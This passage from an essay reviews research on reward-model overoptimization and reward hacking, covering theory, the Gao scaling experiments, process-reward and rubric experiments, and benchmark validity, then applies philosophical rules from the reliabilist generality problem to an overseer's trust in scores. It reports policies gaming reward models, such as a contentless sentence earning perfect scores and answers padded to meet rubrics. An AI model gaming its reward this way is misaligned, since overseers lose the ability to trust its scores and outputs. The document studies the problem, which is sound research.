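The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that every accurate reward model leads to high regret. Huang and colleagues also prove that guarantees return under certain conditions, which depend on coverage, a measure of how well the starting policy already represents the comparator's responses. The coverage coefficient is the average, over the comparator's responses, of how many times more probable the comparator makes each response than the starting policy does. A low coefficient means good coverage. In the example, each good response has one chance in 1,000 under the starting policy and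 one in 600 under the comparator, so the coefficient is 1.67.

If the coefficient C is moderate and the developers choose n well, the regret of best-of-n is at most about (C × ε²)^(1/3), again ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the reward scale. If the probability ratio also stays below a fixed limit L for every response, a well-chosen n improves this bound to about (L × ε²)^(1/2). But Huang and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to know the value of n beyond which quality starts to fall, especially for an individual prompt.

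They therefore propose another selection method, InferenceTimePessimism. It discards responses that score below a threshold, then samples from the rest with a probability that grows with how far each score exceeds the threshold. This limits how much more probable any response can become, including one with a mistakenly high score. With a suitable setting, the regret is at most about √(C × ε²), and this guarantee does not weaken as n increases. Huang and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. But the right setting depends on C and ε, which developers may not know.

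Sriraman and Block object to the earlier paper's measures of error and success. Developers train reward models on comparisons, so they rarely have the true numerical rewards needed to compute a squared error. Sriraman and Block instead measure error by how often the reward model and the true ranking disagree about a pair of ordinary responses. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected response is truly better than an ordinary one, with ties counting as half. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the best possible worst-case performance, up to a logarithmic factor. Their upper bound on regret still includes a term that grows with n.

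They remove this growth by drawing many responses, keeping the top 1/M by score, and returning one of those at random. In the 1,000-response example with M = 16, the top sixteenth consists of 62.5 responses per 1,000, of which ten are exploits. The reward model is therefore wrong about 16% of the responses returned, whether the system draws 500 or 50,000, whereas ordinary best-of-500 has an error rate of 99.3%. If the system picked at random among all the responses that pass, 98.4% of those returned would be good, a higher share than best-of-n achieves at any n. Random choice works this well because all the good responses in the example are equally good. Real answers vary in quality, so choosing at random among those that pass would give up much of the benefit of choosing the best.

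Whether win rate is the right measure depends on the stakes. Win rate counts a loss to a better response the same whether the losing response has a clumsy sentence or a fatal dosing bug. Expected reward can give the fatal bug much more weight. Guarantees in terms of expected reward are therefore closer to what a hospital overseer needs, even though they are harder to obtain and assume a numerical scale of quality that nobody has.

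### Hackable reward functions

One can also leave frequencies aside and ask whether pursuing a proxy reward could ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this possibility formally. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns according to one reward function, and J₂(π) the average according to another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

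J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement under one reward function but is worse under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because a choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

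In the 1,000-response example, a policy that writes only exploits has a higher average score than the ordinary policy, but none of its responses are good, compared with 60% of the ordinary policy's. The reward model and the true standard are therefore hackable. They would still be hackable if only one in a billion of the ordinary policy's responses were an exploit, because the definition requires only that they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

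Unhackability is extremely demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A reward model can therefore choose correctly between every pair of responses and still be hackable. Suppose three responses have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a reward model gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. One policy always writes the middle response, and another writes the best one 55% of the time and the worst one 45% of the time. The true values of these policies are 0.6 and 0.55, but the reward model gives them 0.5 and 0.55, so it scores the worse policy higher.

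Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needed but their theorem left out. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line. The same paper derives the negative result about larger sets of policies from a more general theory.

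Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, and recommend that developers validate policies trained on them before deployment. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which optimization is unlikely to find, and doesn't account for the size of the disagreement between the two rewards. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Hackability can't replace a success rate, because a reward model may be hackable whether it is wrong about one selected answer in a billion or about almost all of them.

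*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a less strict definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's outputs is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy does. On the 1,000 ordinary responses, the reward model's pass-or-fail verdicts have a correlation of 0.98 with actual quality. The policy that maximizes the score writes only exploits, so the reward model is hackable in this sense too. But this definition compares the reference policy only with the policy that maximizes the score. Best-of-5, which lies between the two, gives the user a good answer 94.2% of the time.

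## Experiments on reward models under optimization

The 1,000-response example used assumed figures for how often a policy writes exploits and how highly the reward model scores them. Nobody knows these figures in advance for a real reward model, so researchers optimize against it and measure how the outputs change. Their results differ, partly because they compared different classes of cases.

### A reward model in place of human judges

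To test whether a score stays accurate under optimization, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of outputs. Human judgments on that scale were too expensive for Gao and colleagues, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated this "gold" model's score, the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. A smaller model's score is called the proxy reward.

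Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and recorded both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are more erratic. One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy reward and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes with a gold reward of 0.55, so the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. The experiment measures how far the smaller models depart from the gold model, and Gao and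 colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. With the starting policy's average gold reward set to zero, the formulas are:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

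R is the average gold reward. The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains from optimization and β how quickly the gains run out.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. Best-of-n loses all its gains at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 2.7 times.

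Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about n = 147. The gain at the peak is 1, which is one standard deviation because Gao and colleagues scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which best-of-n would reach only at about n = 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, although d increased by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, while n increased sixtyfold. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning after seeing the data, so it did not get such a test. That formula also implies an infinite slope at the start of training, so they think it probably fails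 there. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had both gained less and lost less than best-of-n. The methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. To judge how far optimization has gone, an overseer would therefore need to know which method produced the policy as well as the policy's KL divergence.

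### Why random noise cannot explain the fall

Anyone who selects for high scores will tend to select responses whose scores are too high, so some disappointment is normal even with a good reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate its size for a simple case in which the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus noise Z, and the noise is independent of X. If X and Z both follow a normal distribution, the average gold reward of responses with a proxy reward of s is:

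E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When a response scores above average, the formula attributes part of the excess to quality and part to noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal and both averages are zero, responses with a proxy reward of 4 have an average gold reward of 2, and responses with a proxy reward of 8 have an average gold reward of 4. The gap between proxy and gold reward grows from 2 to 4, but the gold reward still rises.

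The same holds approximately if the noise is not normal but stays within narrow limits. In either case, the average gold reward cannot fall as the proxy reward rises, but in the experiments it did. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

If errors were noise of this kind, selection would make an overseer's verdicts more reliable. Suppose X and Z both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a response is good if X is above 0, and it passes if its score is above 0. The reward model then judges 75% of ordinary responses correctly. Fewer than 2% of ordinary responses score 3 or more, and of those that score exactly 3, 98% are good. An overseer who saw only responses with scores this high could trust the score more than its held-out accuracy suggests.

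Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimization then produces answers so long that the extra text no longer helps. These errors depend on the response and accumulate among the highest scores, as the exploits did in the 1,000-response example.

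### Held-out loss and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues conjectured that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if one had more parameters and the other more training data. They compared held-out loss with the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling and found what they call weak evidence for the conjecture. If the conjecture is correct, an ordinary test set can help developers predict which of two reward models will withstand optimization better.

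However, all these reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model's labels, so they may have made similar mistakes. Reward models from different developers could have equal losses but very different errors at the top of the scale.

Larger reward models held up better under optimization, and both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly with size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, since it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes and warn that policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model might not follow this pattern.

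Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, much as stopping the training earlier would have. At any distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

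### High scores and almost no correct answers

In mathematics, researchers can check final answers directly, so they do not need a gold model. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the whole response. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, using only the reward model's scores. They separately tracked how many problems the policy solved.

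The experiment used two reward models. One, from the developer Skywork, estimates how likely a solution is to succeed. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, but the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems. The low score was roughly right at the start because the policy could solve almost nothing. By the end, anyone reading the score as a probability would have expected about 80% of the solutions to be correct.

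The other reward model, from the Qwen family, was trained to detect the first wrong step. The average score it gave reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The policy had begun to answer every problem with the same sentence, which announced a solution but contained no mathematics. That sentence had no wrong step, so the score was arguably right about errors and wrong only as a measure of whether the policy had solved the problem.

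Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the rise in the Skywork model's score was due to wording. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.25, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain from training. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered a larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average. A developer who had run only that second test would have concluded that wording hardly mattered, although the comparison is inexact because the two tests used models of different sizes.

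This experiment was a hard test for the reward models, because a policy that solves almost no problems gives training few correct solutions to reinforce. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) started with a more capable policy of 7 billion parameters, which solved 34.5% of the problems on average across six mathematics benchmarks. Training with its best process reward model raised this to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward was for matching the known correct answer. Optimizing against a learned reward model can therefore work well, even compared with checking answers directly.

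The success depended on strict format rules, with no reward for responses that broke them. When Rahman and colleagues removed the rules, the policy earned perfect scores but solved almost no problems, because the reward model graded material other than the assigned problem. The rules had kept the policy away from a class of outputs that the reward model misjudged, but had not improved the reward model's judgment of mathematics.

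### Rubrics with a weaker and a stronger verifier

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer that a program can check. For these, developers sometimes write a rubric for each prompt, which lists weighted criteria for a good response. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. The rubric and the verifier therefore function together as a reward model.

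Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. They checked the verifiers against a panel of three more capable language models from different companies. On the untrained policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

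Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the verifier counted as met but had not at the previous checkpoint. They calculated the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
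| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The agreement rates rank the verifiers correctly but are a poor guide to how many new credits are wrong. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. This figure is not directly comparable with the 65%, which is a share of new credits. But the share of new credits that are wrong is more relevant to judging whether a rising reward means that the answers have improved.

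The errors became more frequent but stayed mostly the same in kind. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases of wrongly given credit by cause, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. Each cause's share of the errors barely changed during training or between verifiers, although the weaker verifier made about seven times as many errors. This resembles the 1,000-response example, where the reward model's mistakes stayed the same but optimization made them more common.

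Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the panel is not ground truth. Its members agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, but they may share the verifiers' blind spots. Requiring all three to reject a credit probably makes the reported rates too low. The researchers trained only one policy for each combination of field and verifier, so small differences could be due to chance. The rise under the weaker verifier is better supported, because it also appeared in medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

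In a further test, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger verifier and had the panel compare its responses with the untrained policy's. The panel compared the same responses twice, once with the rubric and once without it. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses had improved by 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 points in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including specified content, and less than 9% depended on avoiding mistakes or other faults.

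Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, are only partly reassuring. Under the weaker verifier, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the stronger verifier it kept rising. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards the presence of content, so adding content can raise its scores too.

A success rate therefore depends on both the class of cases and what the overseer believes. The same score can be a reliable basis for believing that an answer meets the rubric but not for believing that the answer is good.

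### Best-of-5 on questions without an answer

Milder selection can have the opposite effect. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied questions that press for a definite conclusion when the supplied evidence does not support one, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient. For each question, they prepared a certificate listing which claims the evidence does and does not permit, and a language model checked answers against it.

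In one of their tests, a language model wrote a rubric for each of 18 questions without seeing the certificate. Another model, which never saw the rubric, wrote five answers to each question, and a judge scored them by the rubric. The highest-scoring answer violated the certificate on 5 of the 18 questions (27.8%), while a random choice among the five answers would have violated it 44.4% of the time. On those five questions, none of the answers was honest, so no method of choosing could have succeeded. On the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest, while a random choice would have been dishonest about 23% of the time.

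The questions came from a set of 45 that Qin and colleagues had assembled because an attacker had often exploited rubrics written for them. In that earlier test, the attacker read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. Across a broader set of 150 questions, such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26%, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. A rubric that an attacker can exploit may therefore still be a good guide for choosing among answers not written to exploit it.

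Thirteen questions are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, thirteen successes in a row would occur about 5% of the time. The result also covers only one rubric per question and answers from one model. Best-of-5 is very mild selection, with a KL divergence of about 0.8 nats, compared with 10 nats for the best-of-60,000 that Gao and colleagues tested. Qin and colleagues did not test larger n or reinforcement learning.

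The measured success rate also depends on which model checks answers against the certificate. In another test, Qin and colleagues changed only the checking model and kept the same 45 rubrics, attacker's answers and judge's scores. The share of successful attacks was 33%, 67% or 76% with different checking models. The best-of-5 figures come from a single checking model and might change with another.

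### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses whose relative quality is known. Several studies have examined whether the reward models that do best on such benchmarks also produce the best policies.

RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models used in RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter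 reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses, while with the largest one, response length stayed much more stable.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on a combined test of general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores and the rising reward could not have told the two runs apart. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites similar findings from 2024.

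A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can even lead to a worse policy when used in training. Rahman and colleagues trained one process reward model to judge each step directly and another to write out its reasoning before each judgment. On a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, the first scored slightly higher, at 67.5 against 65.7. But the policy trained with the first solved fewer problems in the later tests, 44.1% against 47.4% for the policy trained with the second. Rahman and colleagues do not draw attention to this reversal, and a single pair of models cannot show how common it is.

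The result also depends on which policy the developers train. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to the original benchmark, compares benchmark scores with results from best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The reward models that came from a different model family than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but fell behind in reinforcement learning. Among reward models that matched the policy, large differences in benchmark score had little effect on training. Six of them had benchmark scores between 59.9 and 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

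This is partly because accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a bound on how quickly training makes a response more probable. The bound's main term is the square of the response's current probability, multiplied by the gap between its score and the policy's average score. Suppose a policy writes mediocre and good responses equally often and very rarely writes a bad one. One reward model scores the bad, mediocre and good responses 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.99 and 1. Both are equally accurate because they rank every pair correctly. But the good response scores 0.25 above the policy's average under the first model and only 0.005 above it under the second, so by this term its probability initially grows fifty times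 more slowly under the second. Training methods that rescale the scores can reduce this difference.

Some of a reward model's mistakes also matter more than others. Misjudging a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect early in training, because the term contains the square of the response's probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy wrongly treats all misrankings as equally harmful, when some are harmless and others help. It proposes measures of accuracy that weight each error by its likely effect on training. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with it was sometimes still weak.

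*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models meant to reflect individual users' preferences, also finds only modest correlations. The rank correlation between reward models' scores on its own benchmark and their results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the two older benchmarks it tested, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. These coefficients are all odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six models were ranked. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

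Benchmark accuracy still has value. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the verifier with much better agreement before training was also better to train with, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models trained on more data withstood optimization better. Benchmark accuracy seems most useful for detecting large differences between similar reward models, but it is a poor guide to which of several good ones will work best with a particular policy.

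### The classes compared

The experiments varied the class of cases in different ways and used different standards of quality.

| Experiment | Starting class | Class after the shift | Standard of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Ordinary outputs of one policy | Best-of-n outputs up to n = 60,000, and outputs during reinforcement learning | Score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model |
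| Tiwari and colleagues | Outputs of a policy that solved almost no problems | Outputs of the same policy after training | Correct final answers |
| Rahman and colleagues | Outputs of a more capable policy | Outputs after training, with and without format rules | Correct final answers |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | All criteria, judged on the untrained policy's responses | Criteria newly credited during training | Panel of three language models |
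| Qin and colleagues | One of five answers, chosen at random | The highest-scoring of the five | Certificate, applied by a language model |
| *RewardBench 2* and *R-Align* | Fixed benchmark responses | Outputs of policies trained with the reward model | Scores on other benchmarks |

Most of these experiments measured the quality of the outputs, but an overseer needs to know how often her verdicts about those outputs are right. As in the 1,000-response example, the scores may become less trustworthy well before the gold reward peaks.

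## Rules for choosing the process type, applied to a reward model

Two hypothetical overseers use the same reward model with the same cut-off and accept every answer that passes. The first receives one response to each prompt. The second receives the highest-scoring of a hundred responses, but hasn't been told this. Using the figures from the 1,000-response example, 98.4% of the first overseer's verdicts are true, compared with 36.6% of the second's. Yet both see just an answer with a passing score. Reliabilism has to treat their verdicts alike if they form their beliefs by the same type of process; otherwise, a reliabilist needs a general rule for distinguishing the two types.

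The rule need not always pick a single type. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, note that the rule could instead pick a set of types for each belief, as long as the types in the set are all reliable or all unreliable. If the second overseer received the best of five responses, 95.1% of her verdicts would be true, and it would hardly matter whether her type mentioned the selection, but it matters a great deal when she receives the best of a hundred.

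Philosophers have proposed several rules. They had perception and human reasoning in mind, so applying the rules to the two overseers extends them.

### The evidence behind the belief

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type depends on the believer's evidence. On his rule, a person's belief that p is justified if and only if she bases it on some evidence E that she has, and "producing a belief that p based on evidence E" is a reliable type. When Smith sees the maple, E is her visual experience and p is the claim that there is a maple near the house. The day of the week and the window pane are not part of the type because she does not base her belief on either.

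Applying the rule requires identifying the evidence, not judging whether it is adequate. The success rate determines how good the evidence is, so mentioning evidence need not be a concession to evidentialism. Comesaña also argues that every adequate theory of justification needs the idea of basing a belief on evidence, so reliabilists may use it too.

Both overseers base their verdicts on the same evidence, so under Comesaña's rule they share the type "believing that an answer is good because it passed". If they each accept the same number of answers, the success rate across all their verdicts is 67.5%. The rule assigns this rate to both overseers, which is far too low for the first and far too high for the second.

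The result changes if the second overseer is told about the selection and takes it into account. Her evidence is then that the answer passed and was the best of a hundred, and a belief based on that evidence is true only 36.6% of the time. Her verdicts are therefore better justified if the developer doesn't disclose the selection, even if she accepts exactly the same answers either way. One could defend this by saying that people should be judged by the information they have. But reliabilism was supposed to let facts unknown to the believer count for or against her belief, and anyone who accepts this defence gives up much of that.

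The rule also doesn't specify how to describe p. If p is the claim that this particular forty-page text is good, every belief of the type is about that text, so those beliefs are either all true or all false. If p is "the answer is good", for any answer, the type includes beliefs about both dosing software and poetry. Choosing a level of detail between these two is the generality problem again, now for the content of a belief. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that Comesaña's rule fails to solve the problem and also commits reliabilism to new verdicts that are plainly wrong. He adds that evidentialism faces no parallel difficulty.

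### The description people naturally give

Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson look for the relevant type in the way people ordinarily describe how a belief came about. They argue that people converge on much the same descriptions, usually simple verbs such as "seeing" or "hearing", and that the relevant type is the one these descriptions pick out. Jönsson makes the rule relative to the person who judges the belief, whom he calls the attributor. In simplified notation:

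j = f(r(t))

Here t is the type the attributor uses, or is disposed to use, in thinking about the process; r(t) is her estimate of that type's reliability; and j is the resulting degree of justification.

Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, takes Conee and Feldman's strongest challenge to be about the everyday concept of justification. If people agree about which beliefs are justified but disagree about which were reliably formed, reliabilism does not capture what they mean by "justified". He sketches an experiment to test this. Two groups watch about twenty film clips of someone forming a belief. One group says whether each belief is justified, and the other says whether it was reliably formed. Close agreement between the groups would support reliabilism. Agreement within the first group but scattered answers in the second would count against it, and Olsson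 thinks Conee and Feldman would expect this result.

Jönsson tested the claim about descriptions and found that participants consistently said a person was seeing, hearing or speculating, and rarely mentioned more specific conditions. This is evidence that people classify everyday processes in similar and fairly broad terms, but not that the broad type is the right one when success rates differ greatly within it.

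If asked how either overseer reached her verdict, most people would probably say that she relied on the score, which again puts both in one type. A machine-learning engineer who knew about the selection might say that the second overseer trusted the pick of a hundred. On Jönsson's rule, each description is correct relative to the person who gives it. The rule also uses that person's own estimate of reliability, so someone who has read only that the reward model is 99% accurate will count both overseers' verdicts as highly justified. The rule may accurately describe how people talk about justification, but it is little use to an overseer who wants to know whether the common opinion of her reward model is mistaken.

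### The same algorithm with the same settings

Jack Lyons's rule, published in 2019, classifies processes by how they work, not by how people describe them. Two process tokens belong to the same relevant type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic characterization and the same parameter values. The algorithm is the sequence of mental steps from input to belief. The parameters are factors that systematically affect how the mind carries out those steps. If an overseer misreads digits when she is tired, for example, tiredness could be a parameter. Lyons says that truth and reliability are not parameters, because they don't affect the processing.

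Each overseer reads a number, compares it with the cut-off and forms a belief. Selection changes which answer appears on the screen, but it doesn't change any of these steps. Counting the reward model's computation as part of the process makes no difference, because the model applies the same calculation with the same weights to every text. Both overseers therefore also use the same process type under Lyons's rule.

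This broad typing seems right in one of Lyons's examples, in which a child works out the product of two positive whole numbers by adding them. The method gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. Lyons holds that the child's belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is no better justified than her other answers. His rule implies the same, because she follows the same steps every time.

The broad type prevents one lucky success from counting in favour of the child's method, which fails almost everywhere. For the second overseer it has the opposite effect, because the reward model's success on ordinary responses counts in her favour even though she never sees an ordinary response. Bad luck on a particular occasion does not explain her false verdicts, since the selection will go on producing them, at a rate of about 63 in every hundred, for as long as she uses this system. This counts against the reply that her verdicts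 are justified but she is in an unfortunate position, like Smith looking out at a film set full of plastic maples.

The rules proposed by Comesaña, by Olsson and Jönsson, and by Lyons give the same result because each picks the process type from the believer's mind or from an outsider's ordinary description of it. When the overseer does not know about the selection, neither the overseer's mind nor the outsider's description reflects it.

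### The broadest uniform type

James Beebe's 2004 rule uses success rates to choose the type. Dutant and Olsson set it out in two steps. First, all members of a relevant type must solve the same information-processing problem, use the same procedure, and share the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same basic mental capacities. This excludes "seeing", which covers many different procedures. It still allows types narrowed by arbitrary details, because if every member of a type meets the three requirements, so does every member that occurs on a Wednesday.

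The second step is meant to remove such details. A feature F is statistically relevant to a type T if adding it changes the probability of a true belief:

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T)

Beebe's rule selects the broadest homogeneous type to which the token belongs. A type is homogeneous if no further feature is statistically relevant to it. Suppose Smith identifies trees more accurately in bright light and at close range. Both features are then part of her type. The day of the week is not, because she does as well on other days as on Wednesday.

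Unlike the other rules, Beebe's rule treats the two overseers differently. Across both overseers' verdicts combined, "believing a passing score" has a success rate of 67.5%. Adding "on the best of a hundred responses" lowers the rate to 36.6%, so selection is statistically relevant and the broad type is not homogeneous. It doesn't matter whether the second overseer knows about the selection.

The rule requires a further division, because some of the answers the second overseer accepts are good and the others are exploits. "Believing a passing score on an exploit" has a success rate of 0%, and "believing a passing score on any other answer" has a success rate of 100%. Only these two types are homogeneous, so the rule counts each of her true verdicts as perfectly reliable and each false one as perfectly unreliable.

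The same collapse occurs in Lyons's example of a child who multiplies by adding. If both numbers run from 1 to 10, adding gives the right product for one of the 100 ordered pairs, a success rate of 1%. The rate is 4% if the numbers run from 1 to 5, 25% if they can only be 1 or 2, and 100% if both must be 2. Each restriction changes the success rate, so each is statistically relevant. The child's belief that 2 × 2 is 4 therefore ends up in a perfectly reliable type, and all her other answers in a perfectly unreliable one.

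Dutant and Olsson prove that this always happens if the rule selects any type at all:

1. Suppose the rule selects type T for a belief that is true.
2. Take all the members of T that produce true beliefs and call this narrower type T+. Its success rate is 100%.
3. If T's own success rate were below 100%, belonging to T+ would be a statistically relevant feature, and T would not be homogeneous.
4. The rule selects only homogeneous types, so T's success rate must be 100%.

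The same argument with false beliefs gives a success rate of 0%. Beebe's first step cannot block the argument, because every member of T+ is also a member of T and meets the same requirements. The rule therefore either finds no type for a belief, which leaves open whether the belief is justified, or finds one and counts every true belief as reliably formed, including a lucky guess.

### Attempts to stop the collapse

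One response is to ignore small differences in success rate. Dutant and Olsson consider a version that counts a feature only if it moves the success rate across the threshold for being reliable. Suppose the threshold is 90%. Best-of-16 verdicts, at 85.1%, are then unreliable as a group, but the true ones among them form a narrower type with a rate of 100%, so every true verdict is still reliable. Another version counts a feature only if it changes the rate by some minimum amount. But the rate of a type that contains both true and false beliefs is always at least 50 percentage points away from at least one of 0% and 100%, so with a minimum of 50 points or less, the type will still divide into its true and false members.

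A more promising response is to restore a restriction that Beebe left out of his rule. The rule was inspired by the philosopher Wesley Salmon's method for assigning probabilities to single events. Salmon allowed a feature to divide a class only if one can determine which members have it without referring to the outcome. This restriction excludes T+, which refers to true belief, and "exploit", since an exploit is by definition a bad output.

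However, other features have almost the same effect without referring to truth. Dutant and Olsson imagine that Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a poor method, but it succeeds much more often when there are maples nearby. Neither the presence of maples nearby nor the presence of maple DNA specifies whether her belief is true. They conclude that the restricted rule measures how likely Smith was to be right in her circumstances, which can be high even when her method is bad.

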